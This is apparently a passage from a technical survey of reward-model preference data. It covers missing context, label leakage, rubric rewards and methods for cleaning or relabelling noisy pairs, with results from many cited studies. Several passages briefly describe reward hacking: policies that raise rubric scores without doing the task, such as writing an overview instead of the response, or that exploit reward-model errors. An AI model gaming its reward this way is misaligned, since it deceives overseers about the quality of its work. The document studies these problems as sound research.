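Real differences will be smaller, so the team needs to check that they are larger than chance would produce. Suppose the full model is right on 72 per cent of 2,000 test pairs and the reduced model on 68 per cent. If the two models disagree on 300 of those pairs, the full model must be right on 190 of them and the reduced model on 110. The standard error of the four-point gap is then about 0.9 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Training each model several times with different random seeds would show how much the gap varies between runs.

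A gap shows that the context contains information that affected the labels and that the reward model can use. The absence of a gap is harder to interpret because it could have several causes. One answer may be plainly wrong in most pairs, so nobody needs the context to choose. Annotators may have favoured longer answers regardless of the prompt, or the reward model may be too weak to use what the context contains. Similarly, in question answering, Joren and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 48 per cent of HotpotQA questions correctly without any documents, so a model's success without the context doesn't prove that the context is incomplete.

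This check also can't detect information that the team never saved. If every record lacks the profile, removing the rest of the context won't show whether the profile matters. The team would have to recover the missing information for some of the pairs, add it to the input and see whether accuracy improves.

### Swapping contexts between examples

The second check uses an existing reward model, so it needs no new training. The team keeps a pair of answers, replaces the context with one from another example and scores both answers again. The team should compare the gap between the two scores before and after the swap, not the scores themselves.

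A random swap shows whether the reward model uses the context at all. A matched swap is more informative because the new context should reverse the preference, for example when a doctor's profile replaces the profile of a patient's son. If the gap between the two responses' scores barely changes over hundreds of matched swaps, the reward model isn't using the profile, even though the record contains it.

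*RMGAP* (2026) describes a similar benchmark, in which a language model wrote a prompt to suit each of several answers in different styles, so the best answer depends on the prompt. For a question about armed robbery, a terse, formal definition suits a request for precise legal wording, while a long, casual one suits a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop. Three reward models from the Skywork family averaged 65 to 70 per cent accuracy on such comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

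RMGAP's prompts state the preference explicitly, so the errors can't be due to missing information at scoring time. A poor result in a swap check may likewise come from the model rather than the team's data. RMGAP also includes two paraphrases of each prompt, which suggests a control. Rewording a context without changing its meaning shouldn't change the score gap, but reward models sometimes rank the responses differently anyway. A swap is evidence that the model responds to the content of the context only if it changes the gap more than paraphrasing does.

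### Whether an autorater shares the blind spots of the models it audits

An autorater often comes from the same family as the policy or the reward model and may share its assumptions. If they all treat a medical question as coming from a layperson, the autorater won't flag that the asker's profession is missing. *RewardBench 2* (2025) provides evidence of a related bias, a slight but statistically significant tendency of reward models to favour answers from the model they were built on. Counting only unanimous verdicts from several autoraters isn't a reliable solution, because people in the study by Malaviya and colleagues often disagreed with such verdicts.

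For the overall share, the gold set largely answers this objection. The correction uses the autorater's error rates measured against human labels, so it doesn't require the autorater to be independent of the audited models. A blind spot they share lowers the autorater's measured specificity. If the gold set represents the data, this widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate.

That answer depends on people noticing what the autorater misses and on the gold set containing the relevant cases. If a blind spot affects 1 per cent of examples, a random set of 115 has a 31 per cent chance of containing none of them. Human labellers can also share the assumption that the asker is a layperson. Mechanical checks help because they compare records with logs, which requires no judgement. The gold-set labellers should also include people who know how the original annotators worked and what they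 could see.

Correcting the share does not correct the individual labels. In the worked case, about 41 of the 1,400 examples that the autorater accepted would lack needed information, and those are the ones most likely to involve a shared blind spot. About 94 of the 600 it rejected would have enough information. A team that deleted all 600 would lose those 94 and still train on the 41.

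## Experiments that give reward models the missing context

A team can try adding the missing context to the reward model's input instead of deleting pairs that lack information. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, tested how much this helps. They built a dataset in which models could only guess without the context. When given the context, their fine-tuned reward model judged almost every pair correctly. On ordinary datasets, the gains were a few percentage points at most.

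### Two sources of error

A reward model that isn't given the asker's profession can misjudge both what a doctor would prefer and how likely the asker is to be a doctor. Pitis and colleagues prove that these two errors together set an upper bound on the total error.

Let *D*(*z*) be the true difference in utility between two answers for people in context *z*, and let *p*(*z*) be the share of people sending the prompt who are in that context. The true difference for the prompt is the average, *D* = Σ *p*(*z*) × *D*(*z*). The proof treats the reward model's own difference, *E*, as an average of the same kind, with estimated differences *E*(*z*) and estimated shares *q*(*z*). Adding and subtracting Σ *p*(*z*) × *E*(*z*) then gives

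*D* − *E* = Σ *p*(*z*) × [*D*(*z*) − *E*(*z*)] + Σ *E*(*z*) × [*p*(*z*) − *q*(*z*)]

Positive and negative terms can cancel, so taking the absolute value of each one gives an upper limit:

|*D* − *E*| ≤ Σ *p*(*z*) × |*D*(*z*) − *E*(*z*)| + Σ |*E*(*z*)| × |*p*(*z*) − *q*(*z*)|

The first sum is the error in predicting the preference given the context. The second is the error in inferring the context, which matters more when the predicted preference is strong.

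For the colchicine question, suppose that 30 per cent of askers are doctors. Doctors rate the technical answer 2 points higher than the plain one, and laypeople rate it 1 point lower, so the plain answer is better by 0.1 on average. The reward model's estimates of these differences, 1.5 and −1.2, are roughly right, but it gives doctors a weight of 50 per cent. Its average is therefore 0.15, and it ranks the technical answer first. The prediction error is 0.29 and the inference error is 0.54, so the total error can be at most 0.83. The actual error is only 0.25 because the two errors have opposite signs and partly cancel. If the input includes the asker's profile, the inference error disappears and the model ranks the answers correctly for both groups.

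The bound can fall while the actual error rises, so it does not prove that adding context will help. It also measures error against average utility, whereas ordinary training ranks answers by Borda count.

As the context specifies more, the difficulty shifts from predicting the preference to inferring the context. With no context, all the error is in predicting the preference. If the context is "the preferred response is A", prediction is trivial, but inferring the context is as hard as finding the best answer. Pitis and colleagues expect the most useful contexts to lie in between, such as a user profile that applies to many prompts.

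### Pairs whose preference reverses

To test whether models can use context, the researchers needed pairs in which the context decides the preference. Preference Bench, an existing dataset with written criteria, was unsuitable because models chose correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time without the criteria. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 Turbo create a dataset of "reasonable preference reversals" (RPR).

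In one example, a user asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Answer A covers vitamin C, manganese and the topping's invention in Canada in the 1960s. Answer B covers demand, sales and supply chains. One criterion is nutritional facts and history, which favours A, and the other is the economic impact on the food industry, which favours B. The dataset also matches each criterion with a scenario, the first about a student writing the essay for a nutrition class and the second about a student preparing for a business competition.

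The process started with 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria and two good answers, and then, for each criterion, a scenario that implied it without stating it. The researchers then had GPT-4 Turbo check the results and reject anything doubtful, which left 10,167 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing. They also judged 100 examples with criteria and 100 with scenarios, without seeing the labels. Their judgements matched 97 per cent of the labels for criteria and 95 per cent for scenarios.

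Each pair of answers has two contexts that require opposite choices, so a model without the context can't do better than chance. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows results on Multifaceted Bench, a separate set of 918 pairs in which a system prompt determines the better answer. These models scored 50 to 52 per cent on it without the system prompt.

| Model | RPR, no context | RPR, criterion given | RPR, scenario given | Multifaceted Bench, system prompt given |
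|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM (7B) | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 |
| Mistral RM fine-tuned on RPR | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 | 64.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo generated both the fine-tuned model's training examples and the test examples, so the model's score of 98.5 per cent partly reflects training on GPT-4 Turbo's way of writing criteria. Its gain of 10.8 points on Multifaceted Bench is better evidence that it learned to use context in general. GPT-4 Turbo was also at a disadvantage, because it rated each answer separately on a ten-point scale and the researchers broke ties at random.

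All the models did worse with scenarios than with criteria, because with a scenario they have to infer what the person needs. The context a team can recover from its logs, such as a profile or earlier messages, usually resembles a scenario.

The choice of training data also mattered. Fine-tuning the same reward model on 40,000 examples from Preference Bench's companion training set, which also has written criteria, lowered its accuracy on Multifaceted Bench from 67.9 to 64.1 per cent. The version that reached 78.7 per cent used about 34,000 examples, about 20,000 of them from RPR. A likely explanation is that a reward model learns to use context only if its training data contains enough pairs that it can't judge correctly without that context.

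### Small gains on ordinary datasets

Reward Bench contains 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. It has no recorded context, so Pitis and colleagues wrote a one-sentence description of a good answer for each subset. The programming description specifies working code without bugs. Adding these descriptions raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 83.8 to 87.1 per cent and the original Mistral model's from 81.8 to 83.3, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 82.4 to 82.1. On HHH, a set of 222 pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 88.7 to 91.9 per cent.

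Even these gains may be overstated. Reward Bench puts dangerous requests in one subset and harmless requests that only sound dangerous in another. The added sentence asks for a refusal in the first subset and a helpful, detailed answer in the second, so it reveals which kind of request the models are judging. A reward model scoring new answers would have to work that out itself.

The gains were small because most of these pairs don't depend on missing context. A team should therefore measure the benefit separately on the pairs that its audit found insufficient.

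### How added context can leak the label

Chatbot Arena records users' votes but not their reasons, so the researchers had GPT-4 write criteria for 1,000 pairs of answers, in two versions. In the blind version, GPT-4 received the prompt and both answers, chose the one it considered better and wrote a criterion that would lead another judge to the same choice. In the informed version, it also received the user's vote and wrote the criterion that the user had probably applied. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each model agreed with the user's vote.

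| Model | No context | Blind version | Informed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM | 77.6 | 79.3 | 85.9 |
| Mistral RM fine-tuned on RPR | 77.2 | 78.1 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 77.8 | 78.8 | 89.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0 | 77.1 | 85.8 |

The 90.9 per cent does not show that GPT-4 discovered what users wanted, because GPT-4 can write a plausible reason for almost any vote, and that reason then reveals the vote to the reward model. Suppose a user votes by accident for a rambling answer that contains a joke. Given that this answer won, GPT-4 writes a criterion such as "uses humour to engage the reader". A reward model that receives this criterion picks the rambling answer, which counts as a correct prediction even though the vote did not reflect a preference.

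Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that the informed version contains privileged information, and they use it partly to study whether models can infer lasting user profiles. But a team that adds context to old data could easily make the same mistake without noticing, and it would have several effects:

- The measured accuracy would be too high, because nobody has voted on the new answers that the reward model has to score during policy training.
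- The reward model could learn to read the label from the context instead of learning how context affects preferences.
- Wrong labels would become harder to find, because each would come with a reason that supports it.

The safest context is whatever existed before the vote, such as the system prompt or a saved profile. If someone has to reconstruct it, they should not see the label, and preferably not the answers either. Even the context reconstructed without the label reflected GPT-4's own judgement of which answer was better.

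A team can test whether the context leaks the labels by reversing the labels of a few hundred random pairs before giving the pairs to whoever writes the context. If the reward model's output then matches the reversed labels about as often as it matched the real ones, the model is getting the label from the context.

### Profiles inferred from other choices

A user's past choices can be a legitimate source of context if they concern different prompts. To test this, Pitis and colleagues created profiles of five imaginary users and had GPT-4 Turbo label the RPR test set as each user would. One user, for example, prefers precise, practical answers, and another prefers stories and metaphors. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to reconstruct each profile from a few of that user's choices on training prompts, and the fine-tuned reward model used the reconstruction to predict the user's choices on the test prompts.

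| Context given to the reward model | Average accuracy over five users |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| The actual profile | 80.3% |

A profile inferred from 32 choices provided 85 per cent of the benefit of the actual one. Results varied between users. For the user who liked creative answers, accuracy rose from 31.3 to 76.4 per cent, because the model's default assumptions were the opposite of that user's tastes. For another, it rose only from 53.0 to 60.5 per cent.

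Real users would probably be harder to describe. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the original profiles, labelled the choices and inferred the profiles again. The researchers had already discarded profiles that produced inconsistent labels. Real people's choices include mistakes and passing moods, as the repeated ratings in PRISM show.

### Models that ignore the context

Adding context helps only if it affects the reward model's ratings. Pitis and colleagues tested whether it does with two extreme instructions. The "nonsense" instruction calls for a response that makes no sense and a random rating, so if the reward model uses the context, its agreement with the original labels should fall to about 50 per cent. The "negative" instruction calls for examples of bad answers and higher ratings for poor responses, so agreement should fall well below 50 per cent.

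| Model | Nonsense, Chatbot Arena | Nonsense, Preference Bench | Negative, Chatbot Arena | Negative, Preference Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 68.5% | 87.6% | 61.8% | 71.1% |
| Mistral RM | 66.7% | 80.8% | 64.8% | 50.5% |
| Mistral RM fine-tuned on RPR | 53.5% | 54.2% | 51.8% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 45.2% | 28.9% | 35.2% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.8% | 49.3% | 39.3% | 30.9% |

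Prometheus-2 did badly despite training on 300,000 examples with written criteria. The fine-tuned model did much better than the original but still fell short on Chatbot Arena, where it normally agrees with 77.2 per cent of the votes. If it had fully reversed its preferences under the negative instruction, it would have agreed with 22.8 per cent, but it agreed with 51.8 per cent.

The nonsense results are harder to interpret because the instruction contains two different requests. A model that favours the less coherent answer is following the first, which could explain why Llama 3 scored 28.9 per cent.

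Neither instruction resembles the context of a normal conversation, and the same models made good use of realistic criteria in RPR. The tests suggest that reward models combine the context with a general standard of quality, which often outweighs the context when the two conflict. A doctor's profile creates little conflict, since a technical answer can also be good by general standards. The conflict is greater when the right response is to say that information is missing, because a reward model may score any full answer higher than a response that doesn't give one.

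Other research has also produced mixed results. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reviews earlier work on language models as judges, including a study in which the best judges did better without instructions or rubrics.

### Judging answers against documents

Retrieved documents are another kind of context, and they often determine which answer is better. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, introduced ContextualJudgeBench to test whether language-model judges can use them. It has 2,000 pairs of answers, in which each answer either responds to a question using documents or summarises a text. The judges receive an order of priorities:

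1. Refuse if the documents don't contain the answer, and answer if they do.
2. Between two substantive answers, prefer the one that the documents support.
3. If both are equally well supported, prefer the more complete one.
4. If both are equally complete, prefer the shorter one.

Eight splits, each with about 250 pairs, test one priority at a time. Two cover refusals, one for answerable questions and one for unanswerable questions. The other six cover support, completeness and conciseness, with separate splits for questions and summaries.

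Each judge compared every pair twice, with the answers swapped, and had to be right both times, so guessing would score 25 per cent. OpenAI's o1 scored highest of the 20 models, at 55.3 per cent. It chose the substantive answer for 96.0 per cent of answerable questions but the refusal for only 48.4 per cent of unanswerable ones. It scored 15.3 per cent on conciseness for questions, which is worse than guessing and suggests a bias towards longer answers. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer judges may do considerably better.

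Training on ordinary preference data can make a judge worse on unanswerable questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.2 per cent on these questions, while Skywork-8B, a judge trained from it on 80,000 preference pairs, scored 12.0 per cent.

The judges also reached many correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether six judges' explanations applied the right criterion. Counting only the correct verdicts that did so lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. Telling the judges exactly which criterion to apply improved accuracy only slightly, so not knowing the criterion was a small part of the problem.

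*RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) then trained reward models specifically for this task. The researchers took questions and web documents from MS MARCO, a public dataset, and had several language models answer the questions using the documents. DeepSeek-V3 labelled each answer for relevance and for whether the documents supported it. When the documents contained an answer to the question, the researchers paired a relevant, supported response with one that was irrelevant or unsupported. When the documents didn't contain an answer, they paired a response that acknowledged this with one that didn't.

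For the unanswerable questions, they used ones where a document that contributed to the answer was missing from their collection. Related documents often remained, so a reward model couldn't identify these questions just by checking whether the documents were on topic.

The table shows results on ContextualJudgeBench. These reward models score each answer separately, so guessing would give 50 per cent, and the figures are not comparable with o1's.

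| Reward model | Training pairs | All splits | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-2 (20B) | 2,400,000 | 57.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemma-2-Skywork (27B) | 80,000 | 59.7% | 23.2% |
| RAGferee, Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 4,000 | 70.0% | 66.4% |
| RAGferee, Mistral-Small (24B) | 4,000 | 75.2% | 81.6% |

The largest RAGferee model beat the best general reward model by 15.5 points, with a twentieth as many training pairs. Nearly half of that advantage came from the unanswerable questions, which made up only a tenth of the RAGferee pairs. A few hundred examples where the better answer admits that information is missing may therefore be enough to correct much of the bias against such answers.

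Coman and colleagues also trained the models without the documents, and overall accuracy fell to between 52 and 57 per cent. This is strong evidence that the documents mattered, but the models without documents also learned from different examples, because the researchers stopped using factual support to choose the pairs.

The RAGferee models lost their advantage on *RAG-RewardBench* (2024), which has 1,485 pairs about answers based on documents and covers citations, conflicting sources and appropriate refusals. They scored 59 to 63 per cent, compared with 67 to 74 per cent for the general models. When Coman and colleagues removed the documents, the general models lost only 3 to 5 points and the RAGferee models improved to between 63 and 69 per cent.

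Coman and colleagues conclude that RAG-RewardBench mostly tests general preferences, and the small loss for the general models supports this. But the RAGferee models may also have learned too narrow a standard. Their training labels came from one language model, and the researchers did not compare them with human judgements. People would need to label some of the pairs on which the two kinds of reward model disagree, to find out which is right.

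### Giving the policy a profile

None of the experiments so far trained a policy. Pitis et al. and Xu et al. tested only reward models and judges, and Coman et al. leave the effect on policy training for future work. A better reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy, because the policy may lack the context or learn to exploit the reward model's remaining errors.

In *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) trained a policy using inferred profiles as context. They chose 50 famous people with contrasting views on subjects such as diet and politics. GPT-4 wrote questions each person might ask and chose the answer that person would prefer. Half of each person's 200 preference pairs used questions suited to their interests, and the other half used questions on which people with contrasting views would disagree. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's choices 78 per cent of the time.

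GPT-4 then inferred a description of each person from a few of the preferred answers, without being told the person's name. The researchers trained the policy with DPO, placing the description before each question, and tested the policy on people whose data it had not trained on. This passes the policy test because the policy receives the same context in training and in use.

For the final comparison, the models answered two questions for each person, and GPT-4 judged which answer the person would prefer. When given a description for each test question, the policy trained with descriptions won 64 per cent of comparisons with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on general preferences. It won 68 per cent of comparisons with its own answers written without the description. Giving Zephyr the description without further training did not help, as it won 45 per cent of comparisons with its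 own answers written without one.

This is evidence that the policy benefited, but with only about 100 questions, the 64 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 points. GPT-4 also supplied the labels, descriptions and final judgements, so the policy may partly have learned the way GPT-4 portrays these people. The policy did worse on reasoning tests with every person's description. Its performance returned almost to Zephyr's level without one, which suggests including a description only for questions that depend on the user.

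### Criteria written for each prompt

Rubrics supply context by stating what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used them to train policies directly. For each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria based on a reference answer. The reward can be a weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets:

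reward = Σ (weight × 1 if met, 0 if not) / Σ weights

Alternatively, a judge reads all the criteria and gives the answer one overall rating. This method worked best. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each prompt during training.

On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the best version scored up to 31 per cent higher in relative terms than a policy trained on ratings from a judge that was given no criteria. It also did up to 7 per cent better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that doesn't use rubrics. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked less well than criteria written for each prompt.

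A smaller experiment helps separate the effect of new information from that of the rubric format. All the policies in the table were trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had besides the prompt and the policy's answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
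| Criteria that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Criteria written without a reference answer added 8.1 points, although they contained nothing about the user or the case that wasn't in the prompt. That gain probably comes from a stronger model's medical knowledge and from breaking the judgement into smaller steps. Using a reference answer to write the criteria added another 3.9 points, and information from outside the prompt can explain only this second gain. The benchmark's scoring also uses rubrics, which may favour policies trained on rubrics.

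In terms of the bound, a rubric makes the preference easier to predict but can still be based on the wrong context, as when GPT-5.1 had to guess the asker's profession in the project by Lyu and colleagues. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats a rubric as one estimate drawn from a range of possible criteria. It describes reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing what was intended, as overfitting to that estimate.

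How a team writes its criteria affects how much information reaches the judge. In the template from *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the judge receives only the question, the response and a single criterion, and answers "yes", "part" or "no", so each criterion has to include any context it depends on. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares criteria based on the instruction alone with criteria based on both the instruction and candidate answers. The instruction-only criteria read more naturally, but GPT-4o rated them less objective and worse overall.

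Policies can also learn to satisfy a list of criteria without doing the task. In early experiments for the checklist paper, models sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on 402 prompts, with an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria each. The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then declined. The policy improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, but still failed some about content and facts.

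Using the same verdicts better can also help. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) estimate how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from bad ones, instead of adding up fixed points. Their policy scored 1.7 points higher on average across four test sets than one trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. On difficult medical and science criteria, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points.

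*MetaRubric* (2026) proposes a check for rubrics that resembles removing the context from a preference pair. The check removes the evidence a criterion requires and tests whether the judge still gives credit for meeting the criterion. If so, the policy can earn the reward without meeting the requirement, however much information the criterion contains.

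## Experiments that filter, relabel or rewrite preference pairs

Dropping doubtful pairs or reversing their labels usually takes less work than restoring context, because a team doesn't have to find out what information the pairs lack. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 such methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. By their main measure, only one method improved the trained policy on all four datasets.

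### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

The methods fall into three families, according to how they choose which pairs to remove or relabel.

- **Language-model judge:** GPT-4o scores both answers, and the method flags the pair if the rejected answer scores higher.
- **Reward models:** the "reward gap" method trains eight reward models on the dataset and flags the pairs where the chosen answer's average lead is smallest or most negative. The voting methods use six public reward models and flag a pair if all of them, or more than half, score the rejected answer higher.
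- **Rules of thumb:** two methods tag each prompt by meaning and keep the 6,000 prompts with the most tags or the most varied tags. Three others use instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which compares how well a model predicts an answer with and without the prompt. An IFD above 1 means the prompt doesn't help.

Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the original and cleaned versions of HH-RLHF, HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback. People and AI systems together labelled PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains harmful prompts. A separate reward model then scored new answers from the trained models. The table shows the average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

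| Method | Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| GPT-4o judge | Remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| GPT-4o judge | Flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Reward gap | Remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Reward gap | Flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| Unanimous vote | Remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
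| Unanimous vote | Flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
| Majority vote | Remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Majority vote | Flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Most tags | Keep 6,000 | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |
| Most varied tags | Keep 6,000 | 6.770 | 3.905 | 7.174 | 6.682 |
| IFD | Remove | 3.972 | 3.843 | 6.244 | 5.826 |
| IFD gap between answers | Remove | 5.817 | 3.992 | 7.105 | 6.750 |
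| IFD gap between answers | Flip | 5.327 | 4.065 | 5.228 | 5.496 |

Cleaning raised the score in 22 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset and lowered it in the other 30. Removing the pairs that a majority of reward models voted against was the only method that raised the score on every dataset. It also raised the score in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm, and in 11 of 16 tests with other base models. The five tests where it failed were all on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2.

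GPT-4o also compared the policies' answers to 200 test prompts per dataset. Policies trained after majority-vote removal won or tied against those trained on the uncleaned data on 65 to 77 per cent of prompts, with a margin of error of 6 or 7 points. Because ties count as successes, two equally good policies would score above 50 per cent. The policy trained on PKU-SafeRLHF after majority-vote flipping won or tied on 55 per cent, even though its average reward had roughly halved.

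Reward models both chose the pairs to remove and scored the results, so some of the gain may reflect preferences that reward models share. Yeh and Li report that people and GPT-4o agreed well on a sample of 50 HH-RLHF comparisons. There was no control that removed the same number of pairs at random. Training on less data may itself have helped, since the policy trained on only the 6,000 HH-RLHF prompts with the most tags scored higher than the one trained on all 160,800 pairs.

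Yeh and Li say that removing 20 to 30 per cent of the pairs works best, but their detailed results for the reward-gap and IFD-gap methods don't clearly support this. By average reward, removing 10 per cent was best in four of the eight cases, 20 or 30 per cent in three and 40 per cent in one.

### Removing pairs or flipping their labels

Five of the methods can either remove the flagged pairs or flip them, which allows 20 direct comparisons. Removal gave a higher average reward than flipping in 16 of the 20, and flipping beat no cleaning in only three.

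Flipping a label assumes that the recorded label is wrong and the opposite one is right. To check this, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. The kept pairs tended to have clear instructions or specific questions. Many of the flagged pairs had a bare greeting, a vague question or a request that lacked necessary material, such as a request for product descriptions that included no product data. If both answers invent the products, flipping the label still rewards an invented answer.

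Such pairs also help to explain why voting did better than a single judge. When both answers to an HH-RLHF prompt were harmful, GPT-4o had to pick one and kept the pair about half the time. The committee's votes were mixed, so it was more likely to remove the pair. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) had already argued that teams need to clean out poor prompts and answers as well as wrong labels.

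On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six reward models reject cut the average reward to 3.3, while removing every pair that a majority rejects raised it to 8.5. This result remains hard to explain, because the larger set includes all the pairs in the smaller one. The size of the difference suggests that the outcome depends on more than the number of wrong labels removed.

Flipping labels can work if the method that chooses the pairs is accurate. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) keeps pairs whose labels match the predictions of two reward models and flips pairs whose labels don't. People agreed with 92 per cent of its flips, compared with 57 per cent of those chosen using one older reward model. The other flips, 8 and 43 per cent respectively, replaced correct labels with wrong ones. Removing the pairs instead would avoid these errors, but would also discard the pairs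 that were labelled correctly.

### Voting among reward models

The idea of using several reward models to find bad labels became well known through Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different order, and calculated a preference strength for every pair:

strength = average over the ten models of [*r*(*x*, chosen answer) − *r*(*x*, rejected answer)]

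A negative strength means that the models, on average, score the answer the annotator rejected higher than the one the annotator chose. This happened for about 25 per cent of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. One of these pairs, about how to study efficiently for a test, had a strength of −5.86. A pair about an outdoor running routine had a strength of 0.003. In both answers the assistant asked what kind of routine the user had in mind, so neither was clearly better.

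Wang and colleagues then split the training pairs into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Flipping the labels in the two lowest tenths turned them into useful training data. GPT-4's labels matched the original labels for 95.6 per cent of the 500 strongest validation pairs, 54.4 per cent of pairs with strength near zero and 16.4 per cent of the 500 weakest.

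The researchers also trained policies with the improved reward models. Besides flipping labels, they tried soft labels, which lower the certainty the reward model must reach, and a margin that requires a larger score gap on pairs with a stronger preference. Training was more stable with the corrected or softened labels. GPT-4-turbo judged the policies clearly better on harmful prompts, with a smaller improvement on ordinary requests.

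These results are from 2024, and later work has changed both steps of the method. PrefCleanBench replaced the ten models trained on the same data with a committee trained elsewhere, and its results favour removing pairs over flipping their labels. Flipping labels with its reward-gap method, the closest to the original, lowered the HH-RLHF score from 6.0 to 5.2.

### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

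Human labels can go to the pairs where a model's label is most likely to be wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, report that this achieves the quality of full human annotation with 6 to 7 per cent of the human effort. The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those labels, and the pairs are put in order of the score gap between GPT-4o's chosen and rejected answers.
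3. The procedure accepts GPT-4o's labels where the gap is large, and flips them without human review where it is strongly negative.
4. People label a batch of the remaining pairs, starting from those with the lowest gaps.
5. A new reward model trains on the accepted labels and four copies of each human label, leaving out many of the doubtful pairs, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers worked on a quarter of each dataset and labelled 4 per cent of that quarter, or 1 per cent of the whole dataset, in each round. On HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7 to 89.6 per cent with 6 per cent of the human labels. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit post summaries, it rose from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent with 7 per cent.

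They then trained policies on the relabelled data. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each policy's answers to those the policy gave before preference training.

| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with randomly chosen human corrections | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with targeted human corrections | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

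However, the "human" labels in this experiment came from the public datasets rather than from new annotation. The researchers had first used a reward model to flip 25 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20 per cent in TL;DR, so that mistakes in the public labels would not penalise the method unfairly. But labels that a reward model has corrected are easier for another reward model to predict, so the accuracy figures are probably too high. The saving in human effort also assumes that annotators always give the corrected label, even on the hardest pairs.

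Policies trained on the flipped labels had higher win rates than those trained on the original labels, at 55.7 against 51.0 per cent on HH-RLHF and 60.2 against 59.4 per cent on TL;DR. This conflicts with the results for reward-gap flipping in PrefCleanBench, which used a different base model and different judges.

In selective correction, a person reviews the pairs most likely to lack information. Besides choosing A or B, the annotator needs a way to record that the answer depends on something the screen doesn't show. *CleanRM* (2026) uses a small set of trusted labels to calibrate training on the rest of the data, because noisy labels alone generally don't reveal how error rates vary between examples.

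### Three measures of a preference dataset

Before choosing a filter, a team may want to know how much bad labels are likely to matter. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) proposed three measures and tested them on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and votes from Chatbot Arena, using reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

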